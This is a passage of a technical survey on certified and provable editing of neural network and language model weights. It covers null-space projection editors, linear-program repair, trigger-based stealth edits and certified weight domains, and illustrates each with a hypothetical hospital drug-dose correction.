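- The singular values that the method keeps must be clearly separated from those it discards. Where the gap is small, the bound on the projection error becomes large. It is capped at 1, and at that value the interference bound says only that an edit of limited size has a limited effect.
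- The key x must be a combination of the projected keys of earlier edits. The bound therefore concerns interference between edits and does not cover the original knowledge in K₀.

The main text's bound on the projection error also differs from the one derived in the appendix, and that derivation drops an error term carried over from earlier steps. Someone judging a certificate would need both points resolved before relying on any number it gives.

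EvoEdit's measured results are much better than its proof would lead one to expect. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.3% of cases, against 66.8% with AlphaEdit. In a separate run of 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts fell by 2% with EvoEdit and by 53% with AlphaEdit. Results were weaker for neighbouring facts, which scored 63.9% after 10,000 edits, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 89.5% for the unedited model. EvoEdit's clearest gains are thus in protecting earlier edits, which its bound also covers.

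### BetaEdit: restoring the penalty

Liu and colleagues accept that P is approximate and restore the missing term, a weighted penalty on ‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖². Their method, BetaEdit, minimizes this penalty plus the error on the new facts, still using only updates of the form ΔP. It also penalizes changes to earlier edits and recomputes P every 1,000 edits to include their keys.

Their theorem compares a MEMIT-style editor that takes earlier edits into account with one that does not, and proves only that the first changes the weights less in total. A smaller total change makes damage less likely, but the theorem sets no limit on leakage. It also assumes that no two updates pull the weights in opposing directions.

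The evidence for BetaEdit's reduction in leakage is empirical, as is the evidence for its performance after many edits. After 10,000 single edits from CounterFact to Llama-3-8B, it still gave the new answer in 73.2% of cases, while every other method tested scored zero. Removing either the penalty or the updated projection also reduced BetaEdit's score to zero. But on the same strict test, correct answers about neighbouring subjects fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, so the edited model lost about half of the neighbouring facts that the original model knew.

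The assumption about conflicts may not hold for the ward assistant. Liu and colleagues warn that it can fail when several edits share a subject, and a hospital may well revise a drug's maximum dose, interactions and children's dose in turn. It can also fail when an edit uses a key other than that of the subject's name. When they used the key of the prompt's last token, a word such as "is" that recurs in many prompts, success on Llama-3-8B fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero by 2,000.

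### CrispEdit: protecting the predictions instead of the keys

Not every change in a layer's output affects what the model writes. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, therefore constrain the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a set of reference texts. Let u be the list of all weight changes. For small u, the harm to those predictions is approximately

½ uᵀ G u

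where G describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the weights move in each direction. Large models have many directions in which it hardly rises, and CrispEdit restricts the edit to those.

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer and the same reference data, every update that an exact AlphaEdit projection allows is also free of curvature, because an update that leaves the layer's outputs on that data unchanged also leaves the predictions there unchanged. CrispEdit therefore has at least as much room to make the edit as AlphaEdit. This result describes the editor's freedom and does not limit side effects. A limit would have to account for three approximations: the formula ignores higher-order terms, the method replaces G with a simplified version that fits in memory, and a cutoff again determines which curvature counts as zero.

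It has the best measured results of the three on general ability. Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the edited models generate free-form text.

| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 50.7 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
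| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.5 | 45.5 | 76.0 |

The conference version of *CrispEdit* reports an average loss of ability below 1% across datasets. The average loss in the table is 0.4 points, but it combines a 3-point loss in science with a 2.5-point gain in mathematics. The new facts were also less reliable than the old abilities. The edited models gave the right new answer 80.5% of the time with a question-and-answer prompt format and 57.4% of the time without it.

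FisherEdit, a similar method from Yang, Fu and colleagues, replaces the projection with a penalty on changes to each weight, set according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. For small updates, the penalty approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models. It could therefore help a supplier aim for a tolerance on that divergence, but the approximation cannot show that the edited model meets it.

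### Combining edits from different hospitals

Suppose several hospitals edit copies of the same model and want to merge the results without sharing their data. If each update has the form ΔP with an exact P, the sum of the updates still leaves the outputs for the protected keys K₀ unchanged. But one published merging method first multiplies each update by a matrix M that gives more weight to the directions that hospital edited. Sugawara and Okada prove that this can break the protection, because M can turn a protected key into a vector that P does not map to zero.

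They tested the combination on GPT-2 XL with 5,000 edits divided among ten participants. About 14% of the merged update, by size, lay outside the permitted directions. Compared with making all the edits in one place, edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7% and the score for neighbouring facts from 64.4% to 60.2%. Sugawara and Okada also derive merging weights that reproduce the centralized result exactly if all participants compute their updates in one step from the same model state. Certifying each hospital's edit would therefore not be enough without also certifying the merging step.

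### What an exact projection would cover

Even with an exact P, the guarantee covers only one layer's output for the keys in K₀ and, because the layer is linear, for every weighted sum of those keys. A new question that resembles a protected one may fall outside the guarantee, because the network may form a key for it that is not such a sum. The usual Wikipedia sample also contains few, if any, of the ward's questions.

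The supplier could build K₀ from the hospital's own list. If K₀ contained the key of every token in a question and its answer, for every edited layer, those layers would produce the same output as before, and in exact arithmetic the answer would be identical. But this uses up the available directions quickly. The edited matrix in Llama-3-8B takes keys with 14,336 entries, so at 20 tokens per question, roughly 700 of the hospital's 20,000 questions could fill that space and leave no room for any edit.

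Half of those 20,000 also come after a question about the corrected drug, so the edited key is already in the context. The layer's output for that key has to change, and attention passes the change on to later tokens. As a result, the higher layers form keys that were never in K₀. An exact projection could guarantee that the model's answer about a second drug's dose stays the same when a nurse asks about it alone, but not when the nurse has just asked about the corrected drug.

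## Changing the model only on chosen inputs

Null-space projection limits the directions in which an edit can change the weights, but the edited layer still processes every input. Other methods correct a listed input, or a region around it, and are meant to leave the model's behaviour elsewhere unchanged. A supplier needs one guarantee that the correction works on the chosen inputs and another that the model's other answers stay acceptable. Most of the proofs concern the first guarantee.

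### Repair as a linear program

A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Changing a weight changes that sum, but it also moves the borders between regions. This makes an exact repair very hard to compute, because an input that ends up in a different region follows a different formula.

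Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by running two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and decides which neurons are on. The value channel uses those decisions to compute the output. The repair changes one layer of the value channel only, so the borders stay where they were, and the output at any input x is exactly

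N′(x) = N(x) + Jₓ Δ

Here Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and Jₓ gives the effect of each change on the output at x. If the requirement is also linear, for example that one output must exceed all the others, then finding the smallest suitable Δ is a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers do this efficiently. If no solution exists, they prove that no repair of this kind is possible in that layer.

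In their example, a network with one input and one output has N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. The constraints involve three weight changes:

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The smallest solution is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2 as required. But the repair also introduces a jump at the input 1, which lies on a border and has no requirement. The output there was −1 before the repair. It is now about −1.6 just below the border and −0.47 just above it.

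The same method can repair a polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains infinitely many inputs. The linear regions cut the polytope into pieces, and because the borders of the regions do not move, it is enough to check the corners of each piece. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur could find those corners only for lines and two-dimensional slices.

Drawdown is the accuracy that a repaired network loses on inputs outside the repair. To measure it, SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, was repaired on photographs that such networks often get wrong, then tested on about 500 ordinary photographs.

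| Photographs in the repair | Drawdown, provable repair (best layer) | Drawdown, fine-tuning (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8.2 and 10.2 points |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 9.6 and 9.6 points |
| 400 | 5.1 points | 11.1 and 13.8 points |
| 752 | 5.3 points | 13.4 and 15.4 points |

The repair does much less damage than fine-tuning, probably because the linear program keeps the weight change small. The figures somewhat understate the damage, though, because they come from whichever layer had the lowest drawdown on those same test photographs. On a network with 13,350 weights that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, the repair made none of 5,466 sampled correct answers wrong, while fine-tuning made 650 wrong. The proof does not cover this result, which was only measured on a sample.

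### A patch for one linear region

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that even a small weight change can alter outputs for inputs far from the faulty one. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output. The patch acts on one linear region, and its output fades to zero outside that region.

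Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must lie between 0 and 2:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The output at (0.9, 0.9) is 2.6, which is too high. All the violations lie in region A, where both neurons are on and so f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. REASSURE builds the patch in three steps.

1. A linear program finds a correction p that brings f + p into the permitted range everywhere in A while keeping the largest change as small as possible. One solution is p = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3. It lowers the output in A by a third, so the maximum falls from 3 to 2. (The correction printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, fails at the corner (0.2, 0.4), where it gives −0.3.)
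2. A support function g equals 1 on A and falls to 0 outside it. The slope parameter γ sets how steeply it falls. With γ = 10, g is 0 wherever an input violates one of the inequalities that define A by 0.1 or more.
3. The patch combines the two as h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K), where K is the largest size that p can have, here 1. On A this equals p, and where g is 0 it equals 0.

| Input | Position | Old output | Patch | New output |
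|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | Inside A | 2.60 | −0.87 | 1.73 |
| (0.48, 1) | Just outside A | 1.48 | −0.08 | 1.40 |
| (0.45, 1) | Slightly further out | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |

Fu and Li's theorem on limited side effects applies to ReLU networks, and they explain how to extend the method to other piecewise-linear networks. If γ is large enough, outputs stay exactly the same in every linear region that does not touch A, and every region that touches A and met the specification before still meets it. The input (0.48, 1) is in a region that touches A. Its output changed but is still between 0 and 2.

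This is a guarantee about the rest, but it is incomplete because the theorem proves that a large enough γ exists without giving its value. Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound to future work. In the example, γ = 10 is enough. For a real network, the supplier would have to show that the chosen γ is enough, which may be hard because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

The theorem also assumes a single specification. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes failures when there are several. If two listed inputs lie in the same linear region but have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict. Where two faulty regions with different requirements meet, the outputs on their shared border may violate both. Corrections for the ward assistant would involve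 many different requirements, since each drug has its own dose.

In Fu and Li's own tests on a small collision-avoidance network, REASSURE repaired up to 87 faulty regions without damaging any of 79 correct ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method damaged up to 8% of the correct regions when it changed the first layer and up to 66% when it changed the last. For a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million weights, Fu and Li attached the patch near the end of the network to keep it manageable. The patch is then local in terms of the network's internal features, but the guarantee no longer holds for regions of the input. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after they repaired the network's errors on 50 images.

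A very local patch also corrects very little. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair a classifier's errors on 100 fogged images of handwritten digits, accuracy on 9,000 other fogged digits did not improve. Each patch is also large. After 500 regions were repaired, one digit classifier had 2,117 times as many weights as before and needed a minute to classify an image.

### Larger networks and a first transformer

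Tao and colleagues' own tool, APRNN, keeps the network's structure and changes only its weights and biases. For each listed input, it requires the same neurons to be on after the repair as before. These requirements are linear, so the repair is again a linear program. To repair a polytope, APRNN first adjusts the network until the whole polytope lies in one linear region, so that it needs to check only the polytope's own corners.

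The number of corners limits this approach. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. The largest box that Tao and colleagues repaired had 16 dimensions and 65,536 corners, and the repair took more than three and a half hours. In a language model, the vector for a single token usually has thousands of dimensions, so repairing a box around even one word of a nurse's question this way is infeasible.

Repairing individual inputs works on much larger models. APRNN took about an hour to make VGG19, an image classifier with 143.7 million weights, correctly classify 50 photographs it had misclassified. Accuracy on 50,000 other photographs fell by 0.72 percentage points.

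If a network has few enough input variables, a repair can cover its whole input space. Tao and colleagues divided the valid input space of the collision-avoidance network, which has five input variables, into 27,600 pieces and repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably obeys five safety rules on every valid input, although its advice may still have changed wherever the rules allow a choice.

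The results were much worse with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. In a three-layer digit classifier with GELU, drawdown was 0.05 points after one correction, 13.24 after ten and 42.21 after a hundred. This is probably because APRNN relies on the straight parts of an activation function, and GELU curves where ReLU is straight. Every correction was still proved, so a supplier who reported only the guarantee on the target would leave out the damage to the network.

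Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, did edit transformers. Their method, PREPARED, propagates bounds through the network with the new weights left as unknowns, so that a linear program can search for weights whose output bounds satisfy the required property. They applied it to sentiment classifiers based on BERT, a transformer that reads text, so that small changes to the input would not alter the label. The proof covers that property but does not guarantee that the classifier's other answers stay the same. A sentiment label is also a far simpler output than a dose recommendation, which a language model writes one token at a time.

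### An edit that fires on one prompt

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, work with full-size language models and prove a probabilistic guarantee about the other inputs. Their edit consists of a detector neuron and a correction. The detector compares the prompt's features, meaning the vector that a chosen layer receives or produces at the last token, with the stored features of one trigger prompt. It fires if the angle between the two vectors is below a threshold, which was about 5.7 degrees in the experiments. The correction then steers the model to the new answer.

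An ideal edit has no effect when its detector does not fire. One version comes close by adding a separate block to the network, whose detector outputs exactly zero when it does not fire. Another overwrites an existing neuron, and losing that neuron can affect any input. On one small science test, GPT-J's score fell from 48.9% to 48.4% with an edit, and by the same amount when Sutton and colleagues removed the neuron without making the edit. Their theorem does not cover the effect of losing the neuron.

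The theorem limits the chance that the detector fires on a random prompt:

P(fires) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n = −1 − log₂ q

The number n is the intrinsic dimension of the features. It depends on q, the chance that two random prompts have features within about 11.5 degrees of each other. Substituting n into the bound reduces it to √q, and the proof is short. If two independently drawn prompts both set off the detector, each has features within 5.7 degrees of the trigger, so their features are within about 11.5 degrees of each other. The chance that both set it off is P(fires)², so P(fires)² is at most q and P(fires) is at most √q.

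Sutton and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 for GPT-J. At that dimension, about one in 210,000 pairs of random prompts is this close, and the detector fires on at most 0.22% of prompts. The hospital tolerates one worse answer in 10,000 requests, so this bound is 22 times too high even for a single edit.

The bound also depends on where the prompts come from. It assumes a fixed trigger and prompts drawn at random from one distribution, and the researchers estimated n from samples such as Wikipedia sentences. Requests on a hospital ward probably resemble each other far more than those sentences do. If one pair in 100 were within 11.5 degrees, the bound would rise to 10%. The bound would meet the hospital's tolerance only if no more than one pair in 100 million were that close. The supplier would have to estimate q from the ward's own requests and allow for the error in that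 estimate.

The guarantee weakens further in long conversations, because the detector examines the features at every token and so has more chances to fire. It also weakens with each additional edit, because each edit has its own detector and the bounds add up. For 10,000 edits the sum is 22, which doesn't limit the probability at all, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The measured rates are far lower. Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 edits at once into GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B, which is not a transformer. No Wikipedia prompt set off a detector. Of 10,877 other prompts from the dataset that supplied the edits, between 0.02% and 0.08% did. These rates are averages, however, and the prompts most likely to set off a detector are those most similar to its trigger. For the ward assistant, such a prompt could be the same dose question about a drug with a similar name.

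### What the methods prove

| Method | Proved about the target | Proved about the rest | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Correct on listed inputs, lines and two-dimensional slices | Nothing | Image classifier, 0.7 million weights |
| REASSURE | Correct throughout the faulty linear region | Distant regions unchanged and correct neighbours still correct, if γ is large enough | Image classifier, about 60 million weights, with locality only in its internal features |
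| APRNN | Correct on listed inputs and polytopes | Nothing, unless the polytopes cover every input | Image classifier, 143.7 million weights |
| PREPARED | Required property holds | Nothing beyond that property | BERT sentiment classifiers |
| Stealth edits | Nothing in advance; the editor runs the trigger prompt to check | Upper limit on the chance of firing | Language model, 8 billion weights |

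The methods that protect the model's other answers do so by changing its behavior on very few inputs. Sutton and colleagues intend each edit to change the answer to a single prompt, and they do not test rewordings. They also show that GRACE works in essentially the same way. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that GRACE protected unrelated answers but rarely produced the new answer.

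Tao and colleagues included the extreme case in their comparison, a plain lookup table that returns a stored answer when the input exactly matches a listed one. It took less than a second to build and had zero drawdown, but it did not correct the answer to any other input. This table would satisfy the ward assistant's "new dose" clause, which lists 25 wordings, but a nurse who used a twenty-sixth would still be told 4 grams instead of 3. The clause on other requests would not catch the error, because it compares the edited model with the original, which also gave 4 grams. The hospital would need another clause that tests unlisted wordings of questions about the corrected drug against the new guidance.

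## Certifying a set of permitted weight changes in advance

Each proof from the repair methods covers only one edit, so a supplier who edits the ward assistant every month needs a new proof every month. The alternative is to prove a whole set of weight settings acceptable before choosing an edit. Any later edit that stays inside the set needs no new proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that this could support the pre-planned updates that the US Food and Drug Administration allows for some medical devices.

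### Locally invariant domains

A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E_P [ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

As before, φ measures error, P is the distribution of protected questions and δ is the tolerance. The condition covers any new weights inside T, whatever data or algorithm produced them, so they can come from a knowledge edit, a round of fine-tuning or a pruning step.

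If the current model is acceptable, the set containing only θ also satisfies the definition, but it permits no edits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest domain they can find. Finding the largest domain is intractable when its shape is unrestricted, so they mostly use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit.

Bound propagation can check a box of permitted weight values. The method usually tracks a range of inputs through a network with fixed weights, but here the input is fixed and the weights vary. For each layer, the method computes a range of outputs from the range of inputs and the range of weights. It then compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer still scores higher, every model in the box answers that question correctly.

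### A box for two weights

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by w₂. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. The specification requires the output for this input to stay between 4 and 9, and the supplier wants to allow each weight to change by up to 0.4.

1. w₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4, so the value after the ReLU does too.
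2. w₂ lies between 2.6 and 3.4, so the output is at least 2.6 × 1.6 = 4.16 and at most 3.4 × 2.4 = 8.16.

Every weight setting in this box is acceptable. If each weight could move by 0.5, the lowest output would be 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 and the box would fail.

For large matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster formula based on the midpoint and half-width of each range. In this example it gives 6 ± (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 3.84 to 8.16. The formula is sound, but this box would fail the check even though it is safe, so the supplier would have to use a slightly smaller one.

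Suppose an editor proposes the weights (2.7, 2.9). Projection moves each weight to the nearest permitted value, which gives (2.4, 2.9) and an output of 6.96. This result is guaranteed to be acceptable, but the original proposal, with an output of 7.83, was acceptable too. Boxes exclude many safe edits in this way. The weights (1, 6) give the old output of 6, but any box containing both these and the current weights also contains (1, 3), whose output of 3 is too low.

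There are also many valid boxes. If w₁ stays at 2, w₂ can range from 2 to 4.5. An edit that needs w₂ = 4 fits this box but not the first one, so the supplier has to choose between them before knowing which edit will be needed.

### Searching for a large domain

The search adjusts the limits of the box to maximize

size of T + λ (δ − worst-case score over T)

The multiplier λ rises while the box violates the requirement, which pushes the box to shrink, and falls when the box satisfies the requirement with a margin. The search needs a score that changes smoothly, so it uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A final check then uses ordinary accuracy, and only the result of that check goes into the certificate. A poor search can therefore produce a small box or one that fails the check, but not a false certificate.

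A larger box can be less useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that were best for learning the next task had appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think that the search keeps widening the limits on weights that hardly matter while freezing weights that the next task needs. They save boxes throughout the search, check each one, and project an update onto whichever box suits it best.

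If several tasks need protection, the permitted set is the intersection of their boxes, which can only get smaller as tasks are added. If the specification concerns a distribution of questions, the certificate must also allow for sampling error, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. That calculation requires questions held out from training, but the published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and compute the box. A supplier should therefore run the final check on questions not used in either step.

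### Tests on images and text

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, had already used boxes of weights in their algorithm InterContiNet. It trains a network on one task, finds a box around the resulting weights, and keeps the box for each later task inside the previous one. In one run, the network classified 95.3% of the first task's images correctly. The guarantee was set to preserve 95% of that accuracy, so accuracy on those images could never fall below about 90.5%.

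A network learned to recognize five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. Its final average accuracy was 98.9% when it was told which pair an image came from, but 40.7% when it had to choose among all ten digits. A network trained on all the digits together reached 98.5% when choosing among all ten. The guarantees covered only the training images.

InterContiNet starts from a large box and shrinks it until the accuracy is acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that these boxes often shrink to almost nothing and that the method is numerically unstable. In their own digit test, on a small network with two convolutional layers and a final dense layer, their boxes left more room for learning. Accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, although every method's accuracy fell on harder versions of the test as tasks accumulated. Training on two tasks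 took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, while ordinary training took 16.

For a test with colour photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then froze everything except its final classifier. In one version, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved, as expected of a worst-case limit.

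The language tests had a similar design. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took embeddings, vectors that summarise a text, from existing language models and trained a linear layer on them to classify texts as hateful or not. They computed boxes that protected accuracy on the original dataset, then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. In a second test, they started with a sentiment classifier for English texts and updated it on other languages. In both tests, the boxes guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, though accuracy on the new one was sometimes slightly lower.

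In all the language tests, only that linear layer changed, while the language models stayed frozen and generated no text. The tests therefore show that a box can protect a simple classifier attached to a large model, which could be useful for a content filter. They did not test whether a box can protect the model itself, although the paper says the framework can in principle handle models of any size.

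The guarantee was also an average, so it would not meet the hospital's "no errors" clause. That clause would require the right answer to each of the 20,000 dose questions to score higher than any other answer throughout the box.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Part of the difficulty is real, because the box includes combinations of weight changes that all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each weight may move by up to 0.001. In the worst case, the output moves by about 4.1. Changes of 0.001 with random signs would typically move it by about 0.06, but the guarantee must cover the worst case. The next layer then receives a wider range of inputs, and its own weights can change too.

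The calculation also allows for outputs that no actual model produces. In the two-weight network, the value h after the ReLU lies between 1.6 and 2.4. If a further layer gives the right answer a score of 3h and the wrong answer a score of 2h, the right answer always wins by h, which is at least 1.6. Bound propagation keeps only the two separate ranges, 4.8 to 7.2 and 3.2 to 4.8. It ignores that both scores depend on the same h, so it cannot rule out a tie at 4.8.

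More layers mean more lost connections of this kind. Changes in the early layers pass through the most later layers, so the search must limit those weights most tightly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. This seriously limits knowledge edits, because methods such as MEMIT change feed-forward layers well before the end of the model. Allowing changes in just one of those layers would help, but the resulting ranges would still have to pass through every later layer.

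Tighter methods exist for ranges of inputs. They bound each output with linear upper and lower limits and trace these back through the network, which preserves some of the relationships between values. The standard version uses each weight's sign to choose between the upper and lower limit. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out that this doesn't work when a weight's interval includes both positive and negative values, so the method must be modified to handle ranges of weights.

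### Combinations of changes to the last matrix

Depth causes no difficulty if only the last matrix, the output head, changes. The output head has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the final feature vector to get that token's score, then predicts the token with the highest score. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) lists weights in the output head that can all change together without altering the predictions.

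For each row k, they add up the largest effect that the permitted changes could have on its score. Reversing the sign of a weight c, for example, changes the score by at most 2|c|v, where v is the largest size that the corresponding feature reaches on the covered texts. The sum over all permitted changes in the row is L_k. If w is the winning token for a text and m_wk is its lead over token k, the prediction is safe when

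L_w + L_k < m_wk for every other token k

Two rows that cannot change need no check against each other. If the winner leads its rival by 1, and the permitted changes can lower the winner by at most 0.7 and raise the rival by at most 0.2, the winner stays ahead by at least 0.1. This calculation covers every combination of permitted changes, so none has to be tested separately. The experiments used a stricter rule that limits each row's change to less than half of its smallest lead, which would reject this example.

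Eamaz and Soltanalian first applied the rule to GPT-2, after giving it a separate output head whose weights differed only in sign. They found 50,623 signs, about 0.13% of the total, that could be reversed in any combination without changing the model's next-token prediction on any of 23,735 short texts. This guarantee needs no confidence level because the calculation covers every one of those texts. However, 82.8% of the predictions it preserves were already wrong in the unedited model.

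For two newer models, they chose the weights on one sample of texts and tested the choice on 8,192 fresh passages. A passage failed if at least one permitted combination could change any of eight predictions, four made with the real continuation supplied and four made as the model wrote its own. The table's cache column gives the number of bits used to store attention keys and values.

| Model | Weights that may change | Length of passage | Cache, keys/values | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
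|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27,550 | 256 tokens | 8/8 bits | 4 | 0.217% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27,550 | 256 tokens | 8/4 bits | 6 | 0.260% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 21,874 | 1,024 tokens | 8/8 bits | 0 | 0.121% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 21,874 | 1,024 tokens | 8/4 bits | 7 | 0.292% |

The limits all hold at once with 97.5% confidence. They cover the worst case among the permitted changes, but their coverage of texts is statistical and based on a sample from Wikipedia. Using the margin rule to choose the weights clearly helps. About 4,980 of the 8,192 passages failed when Eamaz and Soltanalian picked the same number of SmolLM2 weights at random, and between 61 and 69 failed when they ignored margins and picked the weights with the smallest effect on the scores.

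These limits would be too high for the ward assistant. The hospital tolerates one worse answer in 10,000, or 0.01%, but even the SmolLM2 result with no failures gives a limit 12 times as high. The eight predictions also extend only four tokens into the continuation, while most answers about medication are longer.

A prediction counts as preserved if the same token still has the highest score. That token's probability may still change, which matters if the ward assistant samples its answers.

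### How number formats affect a certificate

A language model caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Storing them with fewer bits saves memory and leaves the weights unchanged, but the rounding changes everything the model computes from the keys and values, including the features that reach the output head. A lead that was large enough to withstand the permitted weight changes may then be too small.

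Eamaz and Soltanalian rechecked the 50,623 sign changes on GPT-2 with five cache formats. With 16-bit or 8-bit storage, all combinations remained safe. With 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, some combination could change the prediction on 14 of the 23,735 texts. With 4-bit keys, this was true of 25 texts, whether the values had 8 bits or 4.

Those few texts remove many signs from the certified set. The smallest lead on any listed text sets the limit for a whole row, so a reduced lead on one text can rule out changes that are harmless on all the others. The researchers recomputed the safe set for each format and kept only the 38,783 signs (77%) that appeared every time.

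The software also matters. When Eamaz and Soltanalian repeated the test of 8-bit keys and 4-bit values with a different software setup on the processor, the number of unsafe texts rose from 14 to 18, although the weights and format were the same. The output head used exact integer arithmetic, but its input features came from ordinary floating-point calculations. The researchers could not trace the full difference to a specific arithmetic setting. The 38,783 signs are safe under both setups, but nobody has tested them on others. A certificate of this kind should therefore name the cache format, software and processor for which it holds.

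It also does not cover the effect of compressing the cache, because each edited model is compared with the unedited model in the same format. In a separate test on longer texts, GPT-2 with 4-bit keys and values agreed with the 16-bit version on only 84.4% of predictions. A supplier could therefore change many of the ward assistant's answers by compressing its cache, and the certificate for the weight changes would still be correct.

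### Do the permitted sets contain useful edits?

A knowledge edit has to change at least one prediction, but the permitted changes to the output head preserve every prediction on the covered texts. If the question about the corrected drug is among those texts, no permitted change can correct the dose. Otherwise, a permitted change might correct it, but the method does not search for one. The certificates also apply only if the rest of the model stays fixed, so they do not cover edits by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

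These sets suit changes that are not meant to affect behaviour, such as pruning. So far, they have been too small for pruning to shrink a model much. Allowing at most 1% of 32-token continuations to change, Eamaz and Soltanalian certified 32,768 weights of SmolLM2's output head across two cache formats, or 0.033% of its non-zero weights. The certificate may be more useful as protection against memory faults that flip the sign of a stored weight, provided the faults hit only the certified weights.

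Locally invariant domains are more flexible because the specification can leave some answers unprotected, but a box built without knowledge of the next edit may not contain it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured this on the hardest version of the digit test. Within an ordinary box, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When they used a few examples of that task to decide which weights should stay free, accuracy rose to 73%. The best result without such examples was 39%, and results varied widely between runs. The hospital would be fairly well placed to use this method, since it can expect most future edits to be dose revisions and could use past ones as examples.

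The shape of the permitted set also matters. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, its average score for unsafe behaviour under four kinds of attack was 53.8, where lower is safer. Freezing the 10% of individual weights most relevant to safety reduced the score to 34.0, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4. When they first rotated the coordinates so that each one combined many weights, freezing 10% reduced the score to 14.7. These measurements provide no guarantee, but they suggest that a box that limits each weight separately may be poorly suited to protecting safety behaviour.

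The clearest success is with much smaller systems. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied locally invariant domains to networks that choose moves in simple grid worlds. In one of these, the network has to guide an agent across a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The specification allows any safe move, and bound propagation can check that the network meets it by bounding the total probability of the safe moves. If three moves are safe and their probabilities add up to more than 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. Any unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the most likely move is safe.

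Anisimov and colleagues then moved the holes and trained the network on the new map. On a four-by-four grid, it learned the new map in all ten runs without leaving the box, so it provably remained safe on the old map. Without the box, it also learned the new map, but on the old map it avoided the holes in only one run out of ten and never reached the goal. Learning the new map inside the box was probably possible because the specification ruled out only unsafe moves. By the same reasoning, a specification that fixes the ward assistant's doses but not its wording should permit more edits than one that fixes every token.

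The box protected only safety. In another grid world, where the network collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the retrained network still never took a poisoned apple on the old map, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, no better than without the box. Anisimov and colleagues also state that their theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a network that performs well on either map.

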